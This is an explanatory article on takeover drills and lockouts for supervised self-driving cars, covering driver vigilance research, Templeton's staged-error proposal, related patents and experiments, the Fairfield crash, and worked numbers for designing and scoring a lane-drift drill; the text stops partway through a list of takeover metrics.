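# Takeover drills and lockouts in supervised self-driving software

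## The problem of supervising a car that usually drives well

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads, but the driver is still responsible for catching their mistakes. People do this job poorly when mistakes are rare. Takeover drills and lockouts are two possible remedies. In a takeover drill, the software inserts an event when traffic does not require it, to test whether the driver is ready to act. A lockout prevents a driver who has failed to pay attention from switching the automation back on for a set period or the rest of the drive. Lockouts already exist in cars on sale, while takeover drills appear to exist only in proposals, patents and experiments.

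### What the driver has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, supervised automation, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to correct the software at any time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the software drives without anyone watching it, but may signal the driver to take over.

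A takeover is when the driver resumes control, either because the car signals them to do so (a takeover request) or because they notice something wrong. Conditional automation depends on takeover requests because the driver may do something else until one comes. The difficulty is then returning to a traffic scene they have not been following.

A supervised car can issue a takeover request when its software detects that it has reached a limit. But the software can also fail without detecting a problem, for instance by driving towards an obstacle that its sensors have missed. The driver then has to notice the problem from the view through the windscreen alone, judge that the car will not deal with it, and act.

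Drills have more to offer in supervised (Level 2) than in conditional (Level 3) automation, because a Level 3 car is designed to let the driver stop watching the road, while a driver who does so in a Level 2 car removes the main check on the software. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman rests the whole safety case for Level 2 cars on the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively, which he calls easier said than done. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between a supervised car and a driverless one, which leaves some drivers unsure whether they need to supervise at all.

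### Why attention fades

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how an operator's monitoring of an automatic system in an industrial plant becomes both more important and more difficult as the system becomes more reliable. Two mechanisms contribute to this, and they are easy to confuse.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. It appears even in people who are trying hard. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested for it in a driving simulator. The simulated car held its lane and speed for 40 minutes while drivers watched for hazards that the automation could not detect, namely vehicles stopped at a junction with their front ends sticking into the lane. Detection fell steeply over the drive and reactions slowed. The drivers also rated the work as demanding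 and stressful.

If the decline comes from boredom, an occasional drill gives drivers something to do, but if watching exhausts them, a drill could make the decline worse. Greenlee and DeLucia studied this question in a follow-up with 60 drivers, mostly students. A stopped vehicle appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four for others, and either alternated predictably between the two sides of the road or did not. Drivers caught more hazards when the task was easier, both at the slower rate and when they knew which side to look at. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. According to New Atlas, accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes.

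Those results favour exhaustion over boredom as the explanation for the decline, at least for that task. Each vehicle emerged from fog and stayed visible for about a third of a second, roughly one in nineteen was dangerous, and the right response was to press a button. A driver on an ordinary motorway at night has far less to do, so boredom may matter more there. DeLucia gave New Atlas a different explanation, that people get used to the car doing the driving and grow complacent.

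The second mechanism, automation complacency, is the tendency to check a machine less because it has usually been right. Even a rested driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip if nothing went wrong on the previous fifty. Because complacency comes from the car's good record, improving the software can make the problem worse.

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute recently observed an early stage of this learning. They put 55 licensed drivers, none of whom had used Level 2 automation, through a 15-minute automated motorway drive in a simulator. Each driver first heard one of three short briefings: a minimal one, one explaining how the system senses the road, or one stressing where it stops working. The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 four times. Average trust rose by about 10 to 20 points depending on the group, and the briefings made no detectable difference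 to the increase. Most of the increase came during a short practice drive in which the car worked normally.

After the main drive, the drivers estimated how much of it they had spent thinking about something other than driving. The more a driver's trust had grown, the more mind-wandering they tended to report. The correlation was weak (0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between drivers), and the study's design cannot show that trust caused the mind-wandering. Drivers also made their estimates from memory, just after an emergency.

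The result for the briefing on limits is more relevant to drills. Drivers told about the system's weak points did not wander less than the others. When a vehicle ahead braked hard and the car issued a takeover request, their median response time was 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for the group taught how the sensors worked. One driver in the minimal-briefing group took 22.9 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about half a kilometre at its cruising speed of 80 km/h. With 15 to 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small benefits, but it gives little reason to hope that telling people to supervise will be enough.

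### Templeton's proposal

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, went under a truck that had turned across its path. Tesla told its customers that Autopilot needed a driver's supervision. That July Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who had trained as a safety driver for Google, responded to the crash with an essay on what Tesla might do about drivers who ignored this.

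Templeton (2016), in *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?*, thought the problem arose because Autopilot drove so well. Drivers with cruise control still had to steer, so they kept looking at the road. Autopilot did so much of the driving that some drivers began to trust it with their lives. Most people who over-trusted it came to no harm, which encouraged them to continue, and some had found ways to defeat the checks that required them to touch the steering wheel. Templeton sympathized with the idea that adults may take their own risks, but he wanted a higher standard when they also endanger other road users, as inattentive Autopilot drivers do.

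He did not want supervised automation taken off the road. By his figure, human drivers cause about 12 deaths per billion miles, so showing that software does better would take far more driving than a company could pay staff to do. Google had paid staff to drive 1.6 million miles in its test cars. Customers who supervised their cars diligently could supply some of the miles needed, and he granted that Tesla's safety record up to then broadly supported the claim that Autopilot was safe under an alert driver.

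His remedy started with a penalty. If a car's attention alerts went off too often, the car would disable Autopilot for a period, or for good. People who liked the function would stay diligent for fear of losing it. To this he added what he called fake failures, or staged errors: takeover drills in which the car makes a small, recoverable mistake and waits for the driver to correct it. The sequence he had in mind runs as follows:

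1. The car confirms that nobody is near it in the adjacent lane, then begins to drift towards that lane.
2. If the driver steers back, nothing further happens.
3. If the driver does nothing, the car corrects itself, either at the line or a few inches beyond it, and sounds an alert.
4. The car then disables Autopilot for a while, and after repeated failures it does so permanently.

Templeton liked the idea of having the car drift because this resembles a mistake it might make, so the test would also give drivers practice at watching for steering errors. In replies to readers of the essay on his site, he gave a more practical reason. Tesla's cars had no camera that tracked the driver's gaze, and adding one would be slow and costly, whereas a drift test could run on the existing hardware. He also guessed that a driver would need more than two seconds to notice the drift, which suggests that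 a driver could glance away briefly at the right moment and still pass.

Templeton conceded that keeping the deliberate mistakes safe is challenging, and that the rear radar on Tesla's cars was perhaps not good enough to spot a vehicle overtaking at very high speed. Speed errors are harder to stage than steering errors because the car would have to get too close to the vehicle ahead. To do that safely, it would first need to keep a longer gap than usual, and in heavy traffic other drivers move into long gaps. A driver also has to know what counts as too close before a failure to react can count against him.

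As a safer alternative, he suggested flashing "intervene now" on the windscreen for a second or two and failing anyone who did not take over. This is a takeover drill, in which the car issues a takeover request that the traffic does not require. He thought drivers might well game it. It is also a narrower test, because a driver can respond to a flashing sign without having watched the road.

Other difficulties had more to do with ownership than engineering. A driver who had paid for Autopilot and lost it might expect a refund. A friend who borrowed the car could get the owner banned, so Templeton imagined a special key that enables Autopilot and an ordinary one to lend out. The scheme would also make Autopilot less attractive to people who had bought it so they could pay less attention. Templeton accepted this, writing that for the time being it might be wisest to diminish the value for them.

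One reader asked why anyone would want automation that needs full attention, plus a second automatic system to check that the driver is watching. Templeton answered that people like adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, even though it also needs full attention. That is a fair answer about demand but a weaker one about safety, because a driver using cruise control still has to steer and so cannot stop watching for long. Templeton's own diagnosis of Autopilot depends on this difference.

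The essay offers no experimental evidence that staged errors would keep drivers alert. It also leaves open how often the car should stage them and how many failures should lock a driver out of the function.

### Testing and withdrawal are separate ideas

Templeton presented the drill and the penalty together, but either can be used alone. A car could stage errors purely as practice, with no consequence beyond an alert. It could also withdraw automation without staging errors, based on driver monitoring, which uses sensors to infer attention from gaze, head position or contact with the steering wheel.

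Takeover drills and lockouts need different evidence. A drill is useful as a test only if the drivers who fail it are the ones who would miss a real hazard, and useful as training only if it makes drivers supervise better afterwards. A lockout has to make the roads safer once the driver is steering again. Poor supervision alone doesn't show that it will, since someone too tired to watch Autopilot is also too tired to drive.

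In 2016 Templeton described withdrawing the feature from inattentive drivers as untried in privately owned cars, but production cars have since adopted the practice. Digital Trends (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse, and that the remedy included suspending the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

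No production car appears to use staged errors, though this conclusion rests more on patents than on a full survey of manufacturers' statements. Toyota's North American engineering company filed the patent *Method to Gain Driver's Attention for Autonomous Vehicle* (Caveney, 2016) in November 2014, well before Templeton's essay. *Systems and Methods for Driver Training During Operation of Automated Vehicle Systems* (2021) is the closest match to a staged error. It describes a car that picks an anomalous behaviour, checks whether acting it out would affect anything nearby, and simulates it only if the surroundings meet a safety standard. Its stated purpose is training, and its summary doesn't mention penalties. *Measuring operator readiness and readiness testing triggering in an autonomous vehicle* (Palmer, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) deals with when to test an operator around the switch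 between autonomous and manual driving. These patents show that engineers have taken the idea seriously, but not that it works or that anyone has built it.

Researchers have staged errors with real people in real cars. DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes tests by the German vehicle-inspection company in which participants believed that the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a joystick hidden behind a low partition. After several uneventful laps, participants received either a false alarm or a takeover request blamed on a faulty sensor. Some minutes later, the car drifted without warning. Such experiments show that a car can stage a silent error under professional supervision, but a customer's car would have to do so without that supervision and around other road users.

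### The crash at Fairfield

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, where the highway patrol was dealing with an earlier fatal crash. The car drove at freeway speed through the flares and cones marking four closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, and struck a parked patrol car with two officers inside. Both were seriously injured and left hospital the next day, KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reported. Two more officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way.

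The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old whom investigators found to be sober, told the highway patrol that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on. Full Self-Driving is more capable than Autopilot, a separate Tesla product, but drivers must supervise both. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that the software was running and that the car's data logs could settle the matter. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) found that news outlets disagreed about whether the highway patrol had established it. The driver's account also calls for caution because someone who has just hit a police car has an obvious reason to mention the software.

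A similar crash had happened in Fullerton, in southern California, in June 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024) reported that a Tesla hit a patrol car at the scene of an earlier fatal crash and that an officer jumped out of the way. The driver admitted to using his phone and, as in the other case, was the source of the claim that the car was in self-driving mode.

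If the Fairfield driver's account is right, the car's driver monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or did not stop the car in time. Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera. Digital Trends points out that, according to the owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. It is not known whether any of that applied at Fairfield. Templeton's drift test would not have needed to see the driver's eyes, but it would have had to come after he fell asleep and before he reached the flares.

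## How a takeover drill could be built into driving software

A takeover drill could run as a short routine on top of the normal driving software. Much of the equipment it needs is already in the car, because supervised automation has to track the lane, the traffic and the driver's hands.

Researchers other than DEKRA have also staged steering errors in real cars with an experimenter ready to step in. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes steering failures in a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype hands-free system, on a closed track at up to 110 km/h, with extra equipment that kept the experimenter in control. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW had 20 people drive on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, in a production car they had modified to imitate a hands-free Level 2 system. A trained safety driver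 in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift out of its lane.

### One drill, step by step

In a staged lane drift, the software would go through six steps:

1. Check that conditions are safe. The car needs clear lane markings, a straight road, good grip and empty space on the side it will drift towards. Cameras and radar have to cover that space from well behind the car to well ahead of it. The software also confirms that no alert or emergency function is already active.
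2. Start the event. The software leaves lane-keeping switched on and slides the path that the car follows to one side. The car drifts under full control, and cancelling the drill only means sliding the path back. Lane-departure warnings have to stay silent for these few seconds, or they would give the test away.
3. Wait for a response. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver turns the wheel. Meanwhile, the software repeats the safety checks many times a second and cancels the drill if one fails.
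4. Recover. If the driver steers back, the software yields and then resumes normal lane-keeping. If the car comes within a set distance of the line without a response, the software steers back to the centre and sounds an alert.
5. Tell the driver the result. Once the car is steady, a short message explains that the drift was a test and whether the driver caught it.
6. Record the event. The log needs the planned path, the actual path, the driver's steering and the sensor readings that justified the drill.

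BMW's safety drivers checked by eye that no other vehicle was close and that there was no debris or lost cargo on the hard shoulder, since the car always drifted towards that side. A customer's car would have to make these checks with its sensors. If a drift and return take eight seconds, a vehicle approaching from behind 20 m/s faster than the car gains 160 m on it in that time, so the rear sensors need a range of at least 160 m.

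Witt and colleagues also triggered drifts only when the driver was attentive, because they wanted to know whether an attentive driver could regain control. The Phoenix results therefore cover only people who ought to pass a takeover drill, not drowsy or distracted drivers.

Without a message after the drill, a driver who has just corrected the drift will reasonably conclude that the car is faulty. The log matters most after a crash, when investigators would need to know whether the car had left its path on purpose.

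### The lane drift in numbers

A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.25 m/s, it reaches the line in 3.4 seconds. At a forward speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels about 100 m in that time and points only half a degree away from the lane's direction.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, offer a way to estimate whether a driver would catch this. They had 20 people supervise a simulated car on bends while its steering repeatedly went wrong without warning. Some faults would have taken the car off the road in about two seconds, and others would have taken much longer. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

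time left when the driver takes over = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the start

With 3.4 seconds available, the average driver would take over about 1.85 seconds after the drift began, with about 1.55 seconds left and the car still 39 cm from the line.

Real drivers would probably be slower, because the participants had a fault in every 15-second trial and knew one was coming. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers who have not practised a takeover respond about one second later than those who have. That estimate comes from takeovers with a warning, but it gives an idea of how much surprise slows drivers.

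The software also has to start its recovery before the car reaches the line. If it needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows the drift gently, at 0.5 m/s², the car moves another 11 cm. A designer who wants to stay inside the lane, for legal and safety reasons, might begin the recovery 20 cm from the line to leave a margin for error. The table applies these assumptions to three drift speeds.

| Sideways speed | Car reaches the line | Driver expecting a fault responds | Surprised driver responds | Automatic recovery starts |
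|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 5.7 s | 3.3 s | 4.3 s | 4.3 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 3.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 s | 2.6 s |
| 0.35 m/s | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 1.9 s |

If the car drifted at 0.25 m/s, it would correct itself just before the average surprised driver acted, even if that driver had been watching the road. Slowing the drift to 0.15 m/s would give that driver just enough time, but it would also let a driver look at a phone for three seconds, look up and still pass the drill. No drift speed avoids this trade-off, though letting the car cross the line onto an empty shoulder would ease it.

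These figures are rough. The simulated car travelled at 18 mph on a narrow, curved road, and the researchers measured the time until the driver's position, rather than a wheel, crossed the edge. On the road in Phoenix, drivers put their hands on the wheel and steered between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the car began to move sideways. Several still crossed the line with one wheel. At 0.25 m/s, a car would move only 36 cm in 1.4 seconds, so BMW's drift was probably much faster and easier to notice than the drift in this example.

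A drift is also better at detecting drivers who look away than drivers whose minds wander. Mole and colleagues repeated their test while participants listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters. The added task reduced drivers' safety margin by only about a tenth of a second. Someone absorbed in a phone conversation but facing the road might well pass the drill.

### The following gap in numbers

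Headway is the time a car takes to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. At 30 m/s, a headway of 2.5 seconds is a gap of 75 m, and 1.5 seconds is 45 m. Closing the gap by 30 m takes 15 seconds if the car travels 2 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead. Opening it again at the same rate takes another 15 seconds, so the whole drill lasts half a minute and uses about 900 m of road. The drill fails if anyone changes lanes into the gap.

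The change is hard to see because a vehicle 1.8 m wide grows only from about 1.4 to 2.3 degrees of the driver's view over the 15 seconds. The final gap isn't clearly wrong either, since most adaptive cruise controls let drivers choose a headway between 1 and 2.5 seconds, as *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* notes. Templeton proposed letting drivers set a headway and training them to step in when the car doesn't keep it, which would at least give them a standard to enforce.

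A driver who does nothing may still have noticed the hazard. Safe-D National UTC, a US university research centre, reports a test-track study in which a car with conditional automation braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. Most of the 36 participants glanced at the box and correctly trusted the car to avoid it. A driver watching the gap shrink could likewise expect, perhaps correctly, that the car will brake in time.

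Some drivers might press the wrong pedal. In the simulator experiment in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people took over from automation behind another vehicle. They mostly braked when the situation was critical, but most pressed the accelerator when it was not. Accelerating during a gap drill would bring the car even closer to the vehicle ahead, so the software would have to limit acceleration until the gap had reopened.

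The drill also reduces the room left for braking. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² just as the gap reaches 45 m, it stops after 75 m, so the car behind has 120 m in which to stop. From 32 m/s, the car needs about 85 m once its brakes are on. That leaves 35 m, or 1.1 seconds, before braking has to begin, compared with 2.5 seconds at the original gap and speed. Software can brake within 1.1 seconds, but many drivers cannot. The car therefore has to remain responsible for emergency braking throughout, so that the drill can measure whether the driver would have acted without depending on the driver to act.

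### Practice handovers and displays

In a practice handover, the car issues a takeover request, the driver steers and controls the speed for a while, and then the driver switches the automation back on. The car makes no deliberate error. The drill needs a simple stretch of road, and the car has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) cites a review of 129 studies in which takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car would travel almost 600 m in the longest of those times.

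Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds' notice to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives customers of its conditional automation ten. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested seven seconds' notice on 57 drivers in a simulator, with a collision blocking the lane ahead. Drivers performed best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control. Those who completed the manoeuvre within one second of taking control did worse, which the researchers attribute to rushing or overreaction. Denser traffic led to harder braking and sharper steering.

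A practice handover has no obstacle, so nothing forces the driver to hurry. The results still suggest giving ample notice and choosing quiet roads. However, a practice handover never has a visible reason, and Liang warns that drivers can think a request is a false alarm when it comes much earlier than they need, particularly if they cannot see the reason for it.

The practice handover's larger weakness in a supervised car is that a driver can pass the drill by waiting for the signal, without watching the road. It is the most realistic of the drills for conditional automation, where drivers are allowed to do this.

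Templeton's "intervene now" message has the same weakness, but the driver only has to touch the controls, so the car never leaves its path. The designer has to decide whether to add a sound. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, ran three test-track experiments with prototype cars and concluded that the most effective takeover requests included a non-visual cue. A sound is therefore useful in a real takeover request, but in a drill it would alert the inattentive driver whom the test should catch. A driver who responds to a silent message must at least have been looking towards the windscreen.

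| Form of drill | Realism in a supervised car | Risk | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged lane drift | High: the driver must notice an error without a signal | Moderate: the car leaves its usual path | Fairly hard, although a hand resting on the wheel may resist the drift |
| Staged reduction in following distance | Moderate: the error is slow and looks like normal driving | Highest: the car has less room to brake | Moderate: an occasional glance may be enough |
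| Practice handover | Low: a signal tells the driver when to act | Low on a quiet road | Easy: wait for the signal |
| "Intervene now" display | Low: the driver need not judge the traffic | Lowest: the car stays on its path | Easy: watch for the message |

Of the four, only the drift comes close to the real task at a tolerable risk in a supervised car. The display is mainly useful for teaching drivers how to respond before the car starts making mistakes.

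A car could also call on the driver when it has some reason for doubt, instead of inventing errors. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues fitted a Tesla with a second, independently trained steering program. The program compared its steering with Autopilot's and displayed a warning when the two differed strongly. The difference over one second of driving predicted with 90.4 percent accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage, or the driver would take over, within the next five seconds.

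That accuracy is less impressive in ordinary use. The researchers tested equal numbers of moments before disengagements and at other times, but most moments on a real drive are uneventful. If the error rate were the same for both kinds, the program would give a false warning in about one ordinary second in ten, or six times a minute. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real trouble. The second program may be more useful as a safeguard inside a drill. It could check the planned drift against its own view of the road and cancel the drill if the car strayed further than intended.

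### What could go wrong

The most obvious danger is a vehicle that the sensors have missed. The best protection is for the car to drift towards an empty shoulder and turn back before the line, because it then stays out of other vehicles' lanes. This does not protect a motorcyclist riding between lanes, or someone standing beside a broken-down car at the edge of the shoulder. A more basic problem is that the software judges whether the space is empty using the same sensors whose failures are one reason the car needs a supervisor.

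A startled driver may also steer too hard. Mole and colleagues found that drivers turned the wheel further when they had less time left. By their formula, halving the remaining time increases the steering by about 80 percent. In Phoenix, some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped steady the car, although nobody lost control and the researchers judged the takeovers good overall. A slow drift that starts well away from the line should keep the correction small. The software can also reduce its own steering force gradually when the driver takes hold, so that the wheel does not suddenly go light. BMW does this in the production version of its hands-free system. A driver who wakes up during the drill could still wrench the wheel, and a customer's car has no safety driver to help steady it.

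Other road users cannot tell that a car is leaving its path as part of a drill. A driver in the next lane may brake or swerve, and a driver ahead may speed up or tap the brakes when a car closes in from behind. The software should therefore require a clear zone much larger than the drift needs. This also makes the gap drill less attractive, because it requires another vehicle nearby. Even a distant driver can assume that the person in a drifting car is drunk or asleep and react in ways the software cannot predict from sensor data.

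A real emergency can begin during a drill, so cancelling the drill has to take priority over everything else, and automatic braking and collision avoidance have to stay on throughout. If the software only shifts the car's path sideways, the car can start to return within a fraction of a second. But it may still be half a metre off centre when it needs that space, and a driver who has just seen a message may be responding to it instead of to the emergency.

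The drill software can also fail. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published an analysis of what could go wrong in a generic lane-centring system. The analysis produced 5 safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements. A drill that deliberately steers away from the lane's centre would need its own analysis, including what happens if it starts at the wrong moment or doesn't stop.

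A driver may dismiss a real error as a test. The car eventually corrects itself in every drill, so a driver who learns that waiting is harmless may also wait when the error is real. The best countermeasure is to require the same response to drills and real errors, give no advance sign of which is happening, and penalize waiting, for example with a lockout. The driver then has no reason to work out whether an error is real before correcting it.

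The safety conditions undermine this, because the car stages drifts only on straight, empty roads. An observant driver will work out that a drift beside a lorry is real and that a drift on an empty road is probably a drill. That may help beside the lorry, but it encourages the driver to wait on an empty road, where the car can still hit a barrier. The experiments provide little evidence about this hazard, because neither group of drivers had the chance to learn that most errors would correct themselves. BMW's drivers had two drifts each and heard about them afterwards, and in the simulator study every fault would have continued until the driver acted or the trial ended.

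### From announced practice to unannounced drills

The car should warn a driver before the first staged error. While parked, it can show the driver its messages and have the driver practise taking the wheel and finding the brake. On an empty road, it can then announce a drift and perform it, so the driver feels how the drift starts and how little steering it takes to correct. Next, the car might warn that a drift will come sometime in the next ten minutes. Drills would come unannounced only after that.

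Experimenters prepare people in much the same way. Liang and colleagues gave participants a ten-minute practice drive with takeovers before the test. In Phoenix, each driver's first drift came with an urgent takeover request, and the second came without one.

An announced drill teaches drivers what to do but cannot show whether they were already paying attention, because the announcement prompts them to. The unannounced drill measures attention and carries most of the risk. The software could reasonably require drivers to complete the earlier stages before using supervised automation at all, and to repeat them after a long break or a software update that changes how the car steers.

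Companies could also introduce drills to one type of driver at a time, starting with professional safety drivers, who are trained and paid to watch the car and often have a colleague beside them. Templeton suggested testing safety drivers with staged errors and taking those who fail off the job for retraining. If drills startled or annoyed these drivers, or failed to identify the inattentive ones, they would probably work no better on customers.

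### How often to drill

If real critical errors came every 10,000 miles and drills every 50 miles, the driver would meet 200 drills for each real error. An error that could be real or a drill would therefore be a drill more than 99 percent of the time. At 60 mph, a drill would come about every 50 minutes.

Drivers of older cars got plenty of unplanned practice. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that in road tests from around 2020, Level 2 cars had an adverse event, usually a lane-keeping problem, once every 8 miles on average. Most of these would not have been critical, but a driver would have met about six of them for each drill. Better software removes this practice, which makes drills more useful. It also makes a real error easier to dismiss as a drill. If critical errors came every 100,000 miles, the same schedule would produce 2,000 drills for each one.

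Drilling every 500 miles would bring the ratio in the original example down to 20 to 1. But a driver who used the automation for 6,000 miles a year would face only 12 drills a year, too few to reveal a change in their attention within a few weeks. A car could drill new users often and then less often as they pass, but it should never stop, since complacency grows with experience.

The timing also has to be unpredictable. If each mile carries the same chance of a drill, the driver can't use the last drill to predict the next. If drills average one every 50 miles, a 20-mile commute has about a one in three chance of including one. But the car would have to wait for a safe stretch of road, so drills would cluster on quiet roads and rarely happen in heavy traffic, where supervision matters at least as much.

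Running drills more often also increases any harm they do. If a million cars each ran 100 drills a year and one drill in a million led to a crash, the drills would cause 100 crashes a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many crashes they prevent. Suppose drills reduce the share of real errors that drivers miss by one percentage point, and one missed error in ten ends in a crash. Drills would then prevent one crash per 1,000 real errors. With 200 drills for each real error, they would do more harm than good if more than one drill in 200,000 caused a crash of similar severity.

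To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below that, a company would have to stage about 600,000 drills without a crash, far more than the about 40 drifts in the BMW study.

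## Deciding whether a driver has passed

After a drill, the software needs a rule for deciding whether the driver passed, based on its record of what the car and the driver did. It would be simpler to skip the drill and rely on driver monitoring, which cars on sale already have. The case for drills therefore depends on whether a driver can look at the road, hold the wheel and still not be ready to act.

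### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. In three experiments on a Swedish test track, each driver supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, revealing it about three seconds before the driver's car would reach it. Drivers could also glimpse the obstacle from a bend more than ten seconds before reaching it.

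In the first experiment, the researchers simply asked 30 drivers to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Every driver looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds, one of them for almost 40. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it, five of them after the car had begun to brake.

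In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, but drivers got more help with supervising. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limits and received attention reminders, for instance when a single glance away lasted more than 3.4 seconds. Another 60 received similar reminders and half an hour of classroom training, which covered obstacles that the car would not detect. Half of them also received a reminder if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand, so the experiments did not depend on eye-tracking software.

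The reminders got drivers to watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in these two experiments had their eyes on the road ahead 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

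Victor and colleagues blame the crashes on a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it could do. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. They had been given a lesson on the car's limits, but had then watched it drive well for half an hour.

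The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so having just hit something may have affected their answers. The track had no other traffic, researchers were in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. The 28 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate what would happen on a public road, but it does show that a driver's gaze and hand contact can appear normal just before a crash.

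In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. Drivers typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle, but did not steer until the last second or two. The 46 drivers with high trust showed surprise about as early as the 26 with low trust but steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle compared with 1.9. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group, and about a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake wait until the obstacle looks larger before they act.

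Gaze is still somewhat informative, particularly over a longer period. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found three warning signs during the half hour before the obstacle: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and being slow to look up after a reminder. The first applied to 70 percent of the drivers who crashed. But these signs are hard to turn into a simple limit, because a driver can look at the centre of the road too little or too much. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that hands-off supervised automation makes drivers' gaze more scattered and draws it away from the road centre. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* combines eye fixations with a memory test but still describes the result as an indirect measure of attention.

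No sensor directly measures what a driver expects the car to do. A European patent application, *System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle* (2020), proposes estimating the risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can deliver. A drill tests the driver more directly by giving them something to correct and recording whether they do.

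One of the Volvo experiments included something very close to a drill. After 15 minutes, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and if the driver did nothing, it returned after 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and 15 minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. The rates would be similar if the drift revealed who would miss a real hazard, but the totals don't show whether the same drivers failed both times. A company would need to establish this with far more than 16 drivers before using drills as a test.

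### Four ways to measure a takeover

A drill can record much more than whether the driver responded. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 experiments and found that researchers define even the common measures differently. Most of the measures fall into four groups:

- **Time to first response** runs from the start of the event to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.
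- **Time to effective control** runs until the driver has dealt with the event, for example by stopping the drift, braking to a halt or completing a lane change.
- **Smallest time to collision** shows how close the driver came to hitting something. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. At 70 km/h, a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead is 3.1 seconds away. In a lane drift with nothing to hit, the equivalent is the distance to the line divided by the car's sideways speed.
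- **Quality of steering and braking** covers how hard the driver brakes, how far and how often they turn the wheel back and forth, and how much the car wanders in its lane afterwards.

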